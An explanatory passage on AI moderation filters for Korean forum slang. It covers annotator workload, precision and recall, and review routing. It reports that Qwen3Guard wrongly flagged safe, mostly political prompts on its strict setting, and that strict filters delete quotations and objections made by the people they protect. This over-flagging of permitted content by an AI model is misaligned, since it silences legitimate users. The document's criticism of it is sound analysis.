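A model with broader knowledge can make the same kind of mistake about topics. Chu and colleagues examined the 21 safe prompts that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged on its stricter setting, and 18 were about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. A strict filter on Korean forums would carry the same risk, because much of the slang there is political.

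Keeping a model up to date also requires people to read abuse. Shin and colleagues warned their annotators in advance and advised anyone worried about their mental health not to take part. They still cited fatigue as one reason they could collect only a limited number of human ratings. For TWGuard, people had to check about 2,600 generated prompts, many of them harmful by design, as well as the 2,900 selected ones. Annotators for forum slang are harder to find, since the best ones are people who have spent years reading it.

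Stricter filters also remove comments by people who quote an insult or object to it. If 1,000 comments contain *mamchung*, and 700 attack mothers while 300 report or criticise the word, a filter that deletes all of them has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 70 percent. Those scores might look acceptable, but the filter has deleted every objection, many of them written by the mothers it was supposed to protect. None of the K/DA, K-OMG, LLM-C3MOD or TWGuard experiments scored quotation separately, so their averages could hide this error.

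Sending quotations to human reviewers would help if the system flagged them as uncertain. LLM-C3MOD sends reviewers a comment only when its models disagree, so if all three copies of GPT-4o misclassified a mother's complaint as an attack, nobody would review the decision.
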